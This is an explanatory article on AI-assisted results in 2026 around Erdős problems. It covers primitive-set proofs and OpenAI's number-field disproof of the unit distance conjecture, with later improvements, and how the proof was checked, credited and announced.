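Problem 1217 is about finding long divisibility chains instead of sets that avoid them. The theorem applies to any set A that is dense in the sense that, for some positive Δ, the Erdős sum of its members up to x is about Δ log log x for infinitely many x. Such a set contains an infinite divisibility chain with about Δ log log x members up to x, again for infinitely many x. The proof uses the upward chain from 1, which passes through each n with probability close to 1/(n log n). On average it therefore meets about Δ log log x members of A up to x, and some chain must meet at least that many. The rest of the proof shows that a single infinite chain does so for infinitely many x, partly by bounding how much the number of meetings varies.

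The new proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture starts the upward chains at the primes. Each prime p gets an initial weight of 1/(p log p), for a total of about 1.637. With a small change to the steps from prime powers, the process carries a weight of exactly 1/(n log n) through every number n. Each chain contains at most one member of a primitive set, so the set's Erdős sum cannot exceed the initial total, which is the Erdős sum of the primes.

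Banks and Martin had made a broader conjecture about primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, all from a chosen set of primes. They conjectured that, among these sets, the set of all numbers with exactly k such factors has the largest Erdős sum. For k = 1, with every prime allowed, this is the Erdős primitive set conjecture. For larger k it is false if 2 is among the primes, because it would require the sums over numbers with exactly k prime factors to keep falling as k grows, but they rise after k = 6. Lichtman therefore proposed a version restricted to odd primes, which Alexeev and colleagues proved. Padhi has since shown that the sums over odd numbers with exactly k prime factors fall each time k increases, approaching 1/2.

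The theorem on even numbers is that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than the set {2}, whose sum is about 0.721. Lichtman had already proved the corresponding result for numbers whose smallest prime factor is p, for every odd prime p. The paper also contains a quick proof of an older inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy, but this proof does not give the best known constant for a classical special case, so the new method does not beat the old ones everywhere.

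Other people also took up the idea. Przemek Chojecki used it with GPT-5.4 to solve problem 858, which concerns a relative of primitive sets. A comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858* describes the solution as the messy result of a long exchange with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro, after a single prompt had not been enough. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found analogues for polynomials and permutations. The idea has not yet worked on problem 143, which asks a similar question about real numbers, because the authors see no ordering by divisibility there on which to build a chain.

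### Who did what

The model supplied the proof of problem 1196, including the von Mangoldt weights that made it work. Price chose the problem, wrote the prompt and passed the answer on. He said he could tell only that it "looked like a right solution". Barreto recognized the proof's importance and brought in the experts.

Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. Tao complained on the forum that the proof covered routine steps at length and did not emphasize the most original ones. He and Lichtman produced a shorter version that brought out the main idea.

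Some press reports credited the model with slightly too much of the theory developed later. Heise online wrote that GPT-5.4 Pro had proposed an approach through Markov chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current state. Tao was more careful when he announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, writing that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the key step, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here".

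People developed much of that framework on Bloom's forum in the weeks after 13 April. Tao conjectured that a perfectly balanced weight ν existed, and George Lowther proved it. Sawin and Barreto independently found the formula with the zeta function. The short upward proof depends on all these results, although several of Arb Research's runs had reached the same inequality without them. Tao then used Gemini, Google's model, to search the literature for links between those runs and earlier work on random prime factorizations.

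The work on the other theorems was more of a mix of human and AI contributions. For the new proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture, people contributed the downward chain and suggested the two inequalities that make it work. The authors also used ChatGPT to write code for figures, look for references, proofread and propose further results. Five of the paper's remarks developed from ChatGPT's suggestions, and the authors discarded several other suggestions. They state that they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, using AI-generated proofs as starting points where appropriate.

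Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he means explaining it clearly and connecting it with past and future research. In this case, AI tools made generating and verifying the proof extremely fast. The authors needed three weeks to digest it into even a preliminary paper, and Tao writes that this stage still "requires expert human attention".

Two of the eight authors had ties to OpenAI, whose model they were describing. Alexeev lists OpenAI as his address, and Barreto had said in April that he would soon join its AI for Science team. These ties could bias their account of how much the model did, but they don't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked a version of the proof. Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to formalize the theorem on even numbers and two proofs of the Erdős primitive set conjecture.

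## How does the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture work?

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture by extending the construction that had led Erdős to propose it. Erdős used a square grid, in which some distances occur unusually often because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. The model applied the same idea to larger number systems, where it works better. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist, but algebraic number theorists had already done most of that work for other purposes.

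### The problem from 1946 to 2026

Erdős posed the problem in a 1946 paper in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, where he also proved that n points have at most about n^(3/2) pairs at distance 1. His proof uses the fact that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so no two points can share three neighbours at distance 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to about n^(4/3). Since then people have improved only the constant factor, according to *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*, a page on Lean's website.

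Senger sketches László Székely's short proof of the 1984 limit. The proof starts with a circle of radius 1 around each of the n points. Whenever two points are at distance 1, each lies on the other's circle, so the points cut the circles into E arcs, where E is twice the number of unit distances. The points and arcs form a network, with the arcs as its edges. Two circles cross at most twice, so the drawing has at most n(n − 1) crossings. By a general theorem, a network with more than 4n edges has at least E³/(100n²) crossings. Together, the two inequalities imply that E is at most about 4.6 × n^(4/3).

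Like Erdős, most experts expected the true value to be far below this limit. Nobody had improved on his grid for almost 80 years. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom writes that most of the effort probably went into trying to prove the conjecture, although Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

Progress on a related problem also made the conjecture look plausible. Erdős had asked in the same paper how few different distances n points can have. If no distance occurs more than n^(1+o(1)) times, as the unit distance conjecture implies, then the roughly n²/2 pairs must have at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved a slightly stronger version of this lower bound in 2011, so a consequence of the conjecture was true. Timothy Gowers, another author of the companion paper, writes that he was too convinced by this "story that turned out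 to be incorrect" to think of looking for a counterexample. Bill Gasarch's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, contrasts decades of steady progress on distinct distances with almost none on unit distances.

Evidence for the conjecture also came from other ways of measuring distance, in which another curve replaces the circle. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison cites a 2025 theorem of Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann. It shows that for typical distances of this kind in the plane, the number of unit distances is at most about n log₂ n, well within Erdős's conjecture. The ordinary circle is not typical, however, because its equation involves x² + y², which has a special relationship to multiplication. Both Erdős's grid and the counterexample depend on this relationship.

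### Many equal distances in a square grid

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points with whole-number coordinates is a sum of two squares. The number 65 is such a sum in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so you can move a distance of √65 by going 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the two numbers and reversing directions gives 16 moves, so a grid point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Dividing every coordinate by √65 turns these distances into 1. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²), so a point far enough from the edge has 32 others at distance √1,105.

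Longer steps need a larger grid. In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) counts 1,848 pairs of points at distance √5 in a 23 × 23 grid. The same method gives the other counts below.

| Squared distance | Neighbours of a point far from the edge | Pairs in a 23 × 23 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,012 |
| 5 | 8 | 1,848 |
| 65 | 16 | 2,536 |
| 1,105 | 32 | 0 |

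The last count is 0 because every step of length √1,105 moves at least 24 spaces horizontally or vertically, and this grid is only 22 spaces wide.

The numbers 5, 65 and 1,105 are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17. All three primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and each new prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. It also multiplies the squared distance by the prime, and the number of points has to grow in proportion. The first doubling therefore requires 5 times as many points, the second 13 times as many and the third 17 times as many. The next primes of this kind are 29, 37 and 41. Repeating a prime doesn't keep doubling the number of neighbours, since 5, 25 and 125 give only 8, 12 and 16. As each further doubling requires a larger factor, the exponent in Erdős's n^(1+C/log log n) falls towards 1.

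If every doubling required p times as many points, with the same p each time, the exponent would stay above 1. A set of n = p^t points would allow t doublings and so would have about n × 2^t unit distances, which is n^(1 + log 2/log p). This doesn't work with ordinary whole numbers, because each prime can provide only one doubling. In larger number systems, however, one ordinary prime can factor into many primes.

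### Gaussian integers

The smallest such system is the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They form the square grid when plotted in the plane. The conjugate of a + bi is its mirror image, a − bi, and multiplying the two gives a² + b², the squared distance from 0 to a + bi.

Some ordinary primes are not prime among the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a Gaussian integer at distance √65 from 0. The product (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. The other two choices give their mirror images. Rotating each of these four numbers around 0 by quarter turns gives the 16 neighbours again. Each prime doubles the count because we can choose either a factor or its mirror image.

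Dividing a factor by its mirror image gives a number of length exactly 1, since the two have the same length:

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (2 + i)²/5 = (3 + 4i)/5.

In a grid with spacing 1/5, you can add this number to any point and reach another grid point at distance 1. The new construction uses quotients of this kind in larger systems.

### Numbers with several views

A number field is the system you get by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, along with everything you can then produce by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its degree is the number of fractions you need to specify one of its members. Adding i gives the numbers a + bi, so the degree is 2. Adding √3 as well gives a + bi + c√3 + di√3, so the degree is 4. Every number field has its own integers, which are analogous to the Gaussian integers. In the last example, they include all the numbers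 with whole a, b, c and d.

These integers are too crowded in the plane to form a grid. The number 2 − √3 is about 0.27, its square 7 − 4√3 is about 0.07, and higher powers come as close to 0 as you like, so any disc around 0, however small, contains infinitely many integers of the field.

But no algebraic property distinguishes √3 from −√3. If you replace one by the other throughout, all the arithmetic still works, and the two small numbers become 2 + √3, about 3.73, and 7 + 4√3, about 13.93. Each such reading of the field is called an embedding. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) calls them "views". A nonzero integer can be tiny in one view only if it is large in another. Only finitely many integers stay within a given size limit in every view.

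The fields in the companion paper have degree 2f, for larger and larger f. Their 2f views come in mirror-image pairs, so only one from each pair is needed. Each integer then has f positions, one in each of f planes, which together give a point in a space of 2f dimensions. In that space, the integers are properly spaced and form a lattice, the higher-dimensional version of a grid. The construction takes all the lattice points inside a bounded window, meaning those whose position in each plane lies within a fixed distance R of a centre. It then projects these points by keeping only their positions in one plane. No two lattice points land on the same spot, and the result is a finite set of points in the plane.

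Alon and colleagues use CM fields. They start with a field whose views contain only real numbers and add i. In a CM field, a number of length 1 in one view has length 1 in every view. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore moves the point by 1 in every view, so a point within R − 1 of the centre in every view stays within R of it. Each point in this smaller window then has a neighbour at distance 1 for every available number of length 1. The task is to find a great many of these numbers.

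### How a constant advantage becomes an exponent

*Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026) uses an example from another problem to explain why high dimension helps. Adding pairs of members of the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} gives 26 different sums, and subtracting them gives 25 different differences. If we instead add and subtract lists of d members of the set, place by place, we get 26^d sums and 25^d differences. However large d is, the number of sums is the number of differences raised to the same power, 1.012.

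The counterexample does the same with f in place of d. Suppose the set has at most A^f points and at least B^f unit distances, where A and B stay fixed as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of unit distances is at least the number of points raised to the power log B/log A, an exponent above 1. Unlike the lists in Bloom's example, these points have to end up in the plane, so the construction needs number fields and projection.

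### Making numbers of length 1

In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 gave one choice between mirror images. In a field of degree 2f, an ordinary prime p can break into as many as 2f different factors. When it has all 2f, they form f mirror-image pairs, and number theorists say that p splits completely. This gives f choices instead of one, each with the same penalty.

In larger fields, however, a number may factor in more than one way. Among the numbers a + b√−5, with a and b integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Mathematicians restore unique factorization by factoring into ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a collection of integers of the field that behaves like the set of all multiples of some number, even if no such number exists. Ideals fall into finitely many classes, and two are in the same class if multiplying one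 by a number from the field gives the other. The number of classes, h, is called the class number, and it is 1 for the Gaussian integers.

The numbers of length 1 are built from a prime p that splits completely and a whole number k. Each of the f pairs contributes k factors, in any mixture of the ideal and its mirror image. There are k + 1 mixtures for each pair, so this gives (k + 1)^f different ideals. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one of the h classes contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of them. When all the ideals in that class are divided by one of them, each quotient corresponds to an actual number α, and dividing α by its mirror image gives a number of length 1. Different ideals lead to different numbers, because multiplying any of these ideals by its mirror image gives the same result.

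The Gaussian integers give a small example. With p = 5 and k = 1, the two ideals correspond to 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives α = (3 + 4i)/5, and dividing α by its complex conjugate gives (−7 + 24i)/25, which has length 1 because 7² + 24² = 25². The denominator here is 5², and a denominator of p^(2k) is always enough. The construction therefore divides the integers of the field by p^(2k), which gives a finer copy of the same lattice.

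### A tower of fields

The pigeonhole step produces many numbers of length 1 only if the class number h is not too large and the window contains enough lattice points. Both conditions depend on the field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how thinly the field's integers are spread through 2f-dimensional space. For the fields used here, h is at most the size of the discriminant. Discriminants normally grow with the degree, so number theorists compare fields by the root discriminant, which for a field of degree 2f is the 2f-th root of the discriminant's size.

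Suppose the root discriminant is at most r for every field in the sequence. Then h is at most r^(2f), so there are at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of length 1. With R = 2, the estimates of Alon and colleagues become:

- at most (36 × p^(4k))^f points;
- at least ((2π(k + 1)/r³) × p^(4k))^f unit distances, counting each pair twice.

Both are f-th powers of constants, as the argument requires. The second constant is larger once k + 1 exceeds 18r³/π. Since r stays fixed as f grows, the same k works for every field.

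So the proof needs infinitely many fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant, and one prime must split completely in all of them. Most simple ways of enlarging a field fail because new primes ramify, which makes the root discriminant grow. A prime ramifies when its factorization in the field contains a repeated factor. For example, 2 ramifies among the Gaussian integers because it equals −i(1 + i)². The root discriminant stays bounded if only primes on a fixed list ramify and they do so only mildly.

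In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that a sequence of such fields can continue without end. In an infinite class field tower, each field contains the one before and the degree grows without limit, but no primes ramify beyond the fixed list. A tower is infinite if its group of symmetries is infinite, where a symmetry is a way of rearranging the tower's numbers that preserves arithmetic. A few basic symmetries, called generators, produce all the others, and equations between the generators, called relations, limit how many distinct symmetries there can be. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem shows that a group of this type with d generators is infinite if it has at most d²/4 relations.

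The companion paper's example allows the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify, which gives five generators and at most five relations. Forcing the prime 101 to split completely adds one more relation. The total is then at most six, which is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. Adding i to each field lets 2 ramify as well, so r is at most 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510. Each field in the tower gives a set of points in the plane, and together these sets refute the conjecture.

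### Why the route was hard to see

Many mathematicians knew that Erdős's grid came from the Gaussian integers, and trying another number field is a natural next step. The obvious way to do this is to fix one field and take larger and larger sets of its integers, using more and more primes, but Sawin explains in the companion paper that this only gives Erdős's bound again. Split primes become rarer at essentially the same rate in every field, so the doublings again require larger and larger primes. A field of degree 4, 8 or 100 does no better, so these results give no reason to try a sequence of fields.

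The advantage appears only when the window and the primes stay fixed and the degree grows. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine authors, had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of bounded degree, as Boris Alexeev had suggested. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The size of the primes, the size of the window and the amount of splitting all have to be right at once.

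In early July, Tao posted *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) on his blog, What's new, describing the old and new constructions in the same terms. Suppose the field has degree D and the construction uses t ordinary primes, all of size about T. If the primes split as fully as possible, there are Dt/2 choices to make, each between two mirror images. The set then has about T^(Dt/2) points, and each has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours. The number of unit distances is therefore about n^(1 + log 2/log T), so the exponent depends on the size of the primes. T has to grow as more primes are used, but not as the degree rises.

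| Construction | Number of primes | Degree | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos, 2026 | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

The constant c differs from row to row. The middle construction came from later work with Mythos, Anthropic's model, and needs less number theory. It adds i and the square roots of many primes to the rational numbers, which gives fields whose discriminants grow slowly enough. Alpöge's one-page argument, formalized in *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, uses fields of the same kind. Tao can easily imagine someone discovering the middle construction first and then improving it by adding Golod–Shafarevich towers.

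### The model's own version and its ingredients

OpenAI's model wrote a somewhat more complicated proof than the companion paper's, using many primes once each instead of a single prime many times. With t such primes there are 2^(tf) choices, so 2^t has to outgrow the effect of the root discriminant. The model achieved this by letting more primes ramify. If ℓ primes ramify, the root discriminant is roughly e^(cℓ log ℓ) for some constant c, but one can force about ℓ² primes to split and still have an infinite tower. For large ℓ, a number like 2^(ℓ²) is far greater than any fixed power of e^(cℓ log ℓ).

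Alon and colleagues call this argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers of bounded root discriminant in which infinitely many primes split completely, so there was no need to balance t against ℓ. Sawin had the idea of using just one prime after reading the model's proof. The model also used towers in which the degree grows by factors of 3 instead of 2. The companion paper finds no clear reason for this, apart from a line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" with factors of 2. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) credits Victor Wang with suggesting the simpler towers.

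Several ingredients of the proof were older. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They needed only one suitable number from it, whereas the counterexample needs exponentially many. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres in high dimensions. High-dimensional lattices are a natural tool for those problems. The new step was to let the degree grow for a question about points in the plane, where there had seemed to be no reason to do so.

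### How large the exponent is

OpenAI's original proof shows that some exponent above 1 works but does not calculate it. The companion paper's example gives an exponent of 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38. The excess over 1 is so small partly because the example uses the smallest k that works, about 7.6 × 10^17, so the unit distances barely outnumber the points. Doubling k would raise the excess to about 2.5 × 10^−20. The number of points in even the smallest set in this example has more than 10^18 digits.

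Sawin sharpened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014114. He replaced the class number with a smaller quantity that suffices for the pigeonhole step, and allowed more general lattices than the full set of integers. He also let the chosen primes split a little less than completely. This makes the Golod–Shafarevich condition much easier to satisfy, so he could use more small primes, for which each doubling involves little loss.

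His formula leaves several choices open, including which primes ramify and which split. Emmerich, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treated these choices as an optimization problem. A program that mutates and recombines candidate solutions took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer to reach 1.0152. By allowing 67 primes to ramify, he and a collaborator reached 1.031. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the bounds, a forum user had posted 1.0318 on 21 May, one day after the announcement, using a set of primes that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found. About four days later, Naslund reached 1.03583 by improving both the argument and the choice of primes, also with ChatGPT's help. Tao gave this as the best lower bound in July, although Emmerich mentions values above 1.036 from later in June.

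The factor by which n to the given exponent exceeds n grows slowly, as shown by how large n must be before that factor reaches 2.

| Source | Exponent | Number of points at which the factor reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38 | A number with about 5 × 10^36 digits |
| Sawin | 1.014 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Emmerich | 1.0152 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Emmerich, 67 primes | 1.031 | 5 × 10^9 |
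| Naslund | 1.03583 | 2.5 × 10^8 |

The last column describes the formulas only, again without constant factors. The constructions themselves begin with far larger sets.

### Between 1.036 and 4/3

The best lower bound on the exponent is now about 1.036, and the upper bound is 4/3. *Erdős unit distance exponent* reports Sawin's finding that the method of number fields, lattices and pigeonholes can reach at most about 1.243, so better choices of primes cannot close the whole gap. If the true exponent is higher than 1.243, proving that will require another kind of construction.

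Lowering the upper limit also looks difficult. Tao explains this by replacing the circle with a parabola, so that two points count as a pair if one is a across and a² up from the other for some number a. Take a rectangular grid about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high. It has about n points, and a can take about n^(1/3) whole-number values before the step leaves the grid. This gives about n^(4/3) pairs, so the limit is the best possible for the parabola. Székely's argument works for both curves because it uses little more than how often two copies of the curve can cross. Proving a better limit for unit distances therefore requires using some property of the circle that the parabola lacks.

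Senger describes one such attempt, which he made mostly from 2015 to 2021. He assumed that some sets reach n^(4/3) unit distances and worked out what they would have to look like. A fixed fraction of the points would each need about n^(1/3) neighbours at distance 1, and the points would have to cluster in particular crescent-shaped regions. He hoped to derive a contradiction but got stuck, and published the unfinished work after the AI result revived interest in the problem.

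The new method does not transfer easily to the two closest problems, distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions. In the companion paper, Sawin considers whether number fields could give sets with fewer distinct distances than the square grid. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime contributes a factor of 2 or more, which is enough to outweigh the losses from the discriminant. For distinct distances, a prime p contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, and forcing enough primes to behave as required makes the discriminant grow much faster than the gain. A similar obstacle arises in three dimensions, where an ordinary grid already gives about n^(4/3) log log n unit-distance pairs.

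### Results that followed

Mathematicians soon solved other problems. By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov had used number fields of growing degree to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is, roughly, that for any large finite set of numbers, either the number of distinct sums of pairs or the number of distinct products of pairs is almost as large as the number of pairs. Bloom describes both counterexamples as a small constant advantage enlarged by raising the dimension.

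In *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (June 2026), Cosmin Pohoata gave names to the two ways of enlarging such an advantage. Horizontal amplification means using more primes, as Erdős did, and vertical amplification means raising the degree while keeping the primes fixed. Pohoata used vertical amplification on the Elekes-Rónyai problem, which asks how few values certain polynomials can take on a grid of real numbers.

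He and two colleagues then applied it to repeated distances. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026) constructs a set of n points in which many equal distances remain even after most of the points are removed. The set is a square grid whose coordinates are integers of a high-degree field, limited in size in every view. For some fixed δ > 0, every subset A with at least two points contains some distance that occurs at least about |A|²/n^(1−δ) times, where |A| is the number of points in A. Taking A to be the whole set gives n^(1+δ) equal distances, and rescaling the set so that this distance becomes 1 gives another counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. This construction works for every n, whereas OpenAI's announcement covered only infinitely many values of n.

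The proof avoids ideal classes by counting remainders. When x and y are divided by 5, 9 of the 25 possible pairs of remainders make x² + y² a multiple of 5, nearly twice the one in five expected by chance. In a field of degree d where 5 splits completely, this near-doubling occurs separately for each of the d prime factors of 5. Squared distances between points are therefore far more likely than expected to be multiples of 5. With enough such primes, the squared distances are limited to so few values that some value must occur very often.

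The joint paper proves two consequences with a single set of n points. First, every subset of at least n^(1−δ) points contains an isosceles triangle, if three equally spaced points on a line count as one. This confirms a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. Second, every subset of at least n^(1/2−δ) points contains a repeated distance, so the answer to a question from 2015 is no. On a line, by contrast, any n points include about √n points with no repeated distance. Sungchul Lee first found the result on repeated distances with ChatGPT, independently of his co-authors.

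The same ingredients have also been used on problems further from plane geometry. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* uses fields of growing degree to study how much information two people must exchange to learn whether a point known to one lies on a line known to the other. *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (September 2026) studies how many of the companion paper's numbers of length 1 can be chosen so that none can be obtained from the others by multiplication, division and taking roots, and shows that the maximum is proportional to f.

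*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), from July, uses a single field of sufficiently high degree instead of a tower of fields. It fixes the field and then enlarges the set of points inside it, an approach that gives no improvement for unit distances. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026), from November, uses fields of bounded root discriminant in mathematical analysis, to study an estimate of how strongly certain waves can concentrate.

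## How was the unit distance result found, checked and announced?

OpenAI's model produced the disproof about two weeks before the announcement on 20 May, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published on 21 May. The companion paper's bibliography shows that one of its authors consulted Bloom's page on the problem on 9 May. Before the announcement, OpenAI's staff and outside mathematicians checked the argument, and nine of the outside mathematicians wrote the companion paper.

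### One prompt and one answer

OpenAI obtained the proof while testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, OpenAI's 18-page document containing the proof, describes the procedure in a "Statement on AI Use". An AI wrote the statement of the problem, the model answered it, and an automated grading system reported high confidence that the answer was correct. OpenAI's researchers examined the answer carefully only after this grading. They verified and rewrote it with AI assistance and sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists.

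The prompt asked the model to prove or refute that the number of unit distances is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. Partial progress did not count. Even an upper bound with an exponent below 4/3 would have failed, although OpenAI notes that this would be a major advance on a bound that has stood since 1984. The prompt gave no hint about which answer was right and did not mention number fields.

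The prompt used the sharper form of the conjecture, with a fixed C, while OpenAI's announcement used the n^(1+o(1)) form. Alpöge's one-page argument would have fully answered the prompt. The model proved more than the prompt required, because an exponent fixed above 1 refutes both forms.

Its final answer fills about three pages, which OpenAI reproduces word for word. The answer is terse and cites no papers, but it contains the whole argument, from the tower of fields to the projection into the plane. The rest of the document is a human-edited exposition with added references and explanations.

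The model's final answer was already a proof, so mathematicians didn't need to extract one from its working. Some early accounts overstated the human role. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quoted an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that professional mathematicians had identified the counterexample within a long transcript and extracted the key parts. Scientific American reports that the model's working ran to "hundreds of pages" of logic and calculation, which may be why Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) describes a "125-page proof".

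In a footnote, Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "One shot" means that nobody steered the model through a series of exchanges, but the model may not have succeeded on its first attempt. OpenAI could have run the same prompt many times and kept the answer that its grading system scored highest, and neither the footnote nor the proof document rules this out.

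### The outside check

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had run the October literature search and were at OpenAI by then, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof. Litt was a sensible choice because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers, and he writes that it did not take him long to be convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks checking went smoothly because a complete argument fits into a few pages. He suspects people would have been less willing to go through the details of a longer one.

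Not all nine checked the number theory. Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail, but Noqta named him as one of four mathematicians who had verified it. He first heard of the result from Sébastien Bubeck on a video call and came away thinking the model had proved the conjecture rather than disproved it.

OpenAI chose the reviewers and asked for their comments, so they were not a random sample of experts, but they seem to have written freely. Scientific American reports that they prepared the companion paper without the company's direct involvement, and in her part of it Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard criticized the AI's paper for leaving out closely related earlier work. The published proof document credits Hajir and Maire's method for building towers, but its bibliography still omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh, whose pigeonhole argument resembles the one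 in the proof.

The reviewers could confirm the theorem but not how the model had arrived at it. According to Scientific American, no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the train of thought. The companion paper's description of the proof as generated in one shot is presumably based on OpenAI's account.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

On 20 May OpenAI released the proof, the companion paper (17 pages, not counting most of its references), an abridged chain of thought and a chart of success rates. The proof document includes the model's original final answer. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the company had released only a rewritten proof and a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought, not the model's original output, which is right about the chain of thought but not about the final answer.

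The chart comes from tests that OpenAI ran after verifying the proof. It shows how often the company's models solved this one problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer. Such tests help show whether the first success was a fluke, as Arb Research's ten reruns did for problem 1196. They can't show how often the models solve open problems in general, because OpenAI chose this problem after a model had already solved it. The accompanying text doesn't give the price of the compute.

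OpenAI did not release the model, the full chain of thought or the cost of the run. It also didn't say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve. Without those two numbers, a reader can't tell whether the model solves one hard problem in five or one in five hundred. In the companion paper, Wood makes the related complaint that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Epoch AI describes announced AI solutions in general as "a numerator without a denominator", and adds that companies and users often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.

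Newport guessed that the model was massively expensive to run, but he had no figure. OpenAI does not seem to have since published the cost, the failures or the full chain of thought. It is unclear whether OpenAI later released the model to the public under a product name.

OpenAI later changed how it released proofs. The May announcement did not include a Lean version, so at first confidence in the theorem depended on human readers checking the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), a paper from August, describes a later batch of OpenAI results in which every proof came with Lean code that had no unproved steps and used only the three standard axioms. Even so, one result, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still disputed four weeks after that release. Lean code would have answered doubts about the unit distance proof sooner, but it would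 not have provided any information about the model's failures or costs.

### The claim to be first

OpenAI wrote that this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a "prominent open problem, central to a subfield of mathematics". The claim holds only if the AI solved the problem autonomously, the problem was open, prominent and central to a subfield, and no earlier AI result had met the same conditions.

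Other people agreed that it was a first, with small reservations. Gowers calls it the first famous open problem that AI has solved without human intervention after receiving the problem, though he adds that it is famous "in my mathematical circles at least". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* calls it "arguably the first time" AI has resolved a major open conjecture. The nearest rival is problem 1196, a conjecture from the 1960s on which a specialist had spent years. Another OpenAI model had solved it autonomously five weeks earlier, so the unit distance result is a first only if problem 1196 was not prominent enough to count. Most of the other AI solutions were much less significant. The Decoder reports that people, AI or both solved about 50 Erdős problems in early 2026, and that several of the solutions were at the level of challenging homework.

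The unit distance problem is the more prominent of the two. In their standard reference book, Brass, Moser and Pach suggest that no other problem in combinatorial geometry is as well known or as easy to explain. Alon heard Erdős mention it in many lectures and believes that every mathematician in the field has thought about it. Bloom's site lists 14 places where Erdős wrote about it. It was less well known outside the field. Wood and Arul Shankar, both number theorists, had not come across it until they heard about OpenAI's solution, and Litt knew it only from Bloom's site.

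OpenAI's description of the problem as "central" is defensible in the sense that experts in discrete geometry cared about it and kept returning to it. Alon also argues that it is more than a recreation, because it has close links to number theory and algebraic geometry. The word describes the problem and not the consequences of solving it, and the answer to a central problem could still change little in its own field. Bloom thinks some geometers will be disappointed that the counterexample brings no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

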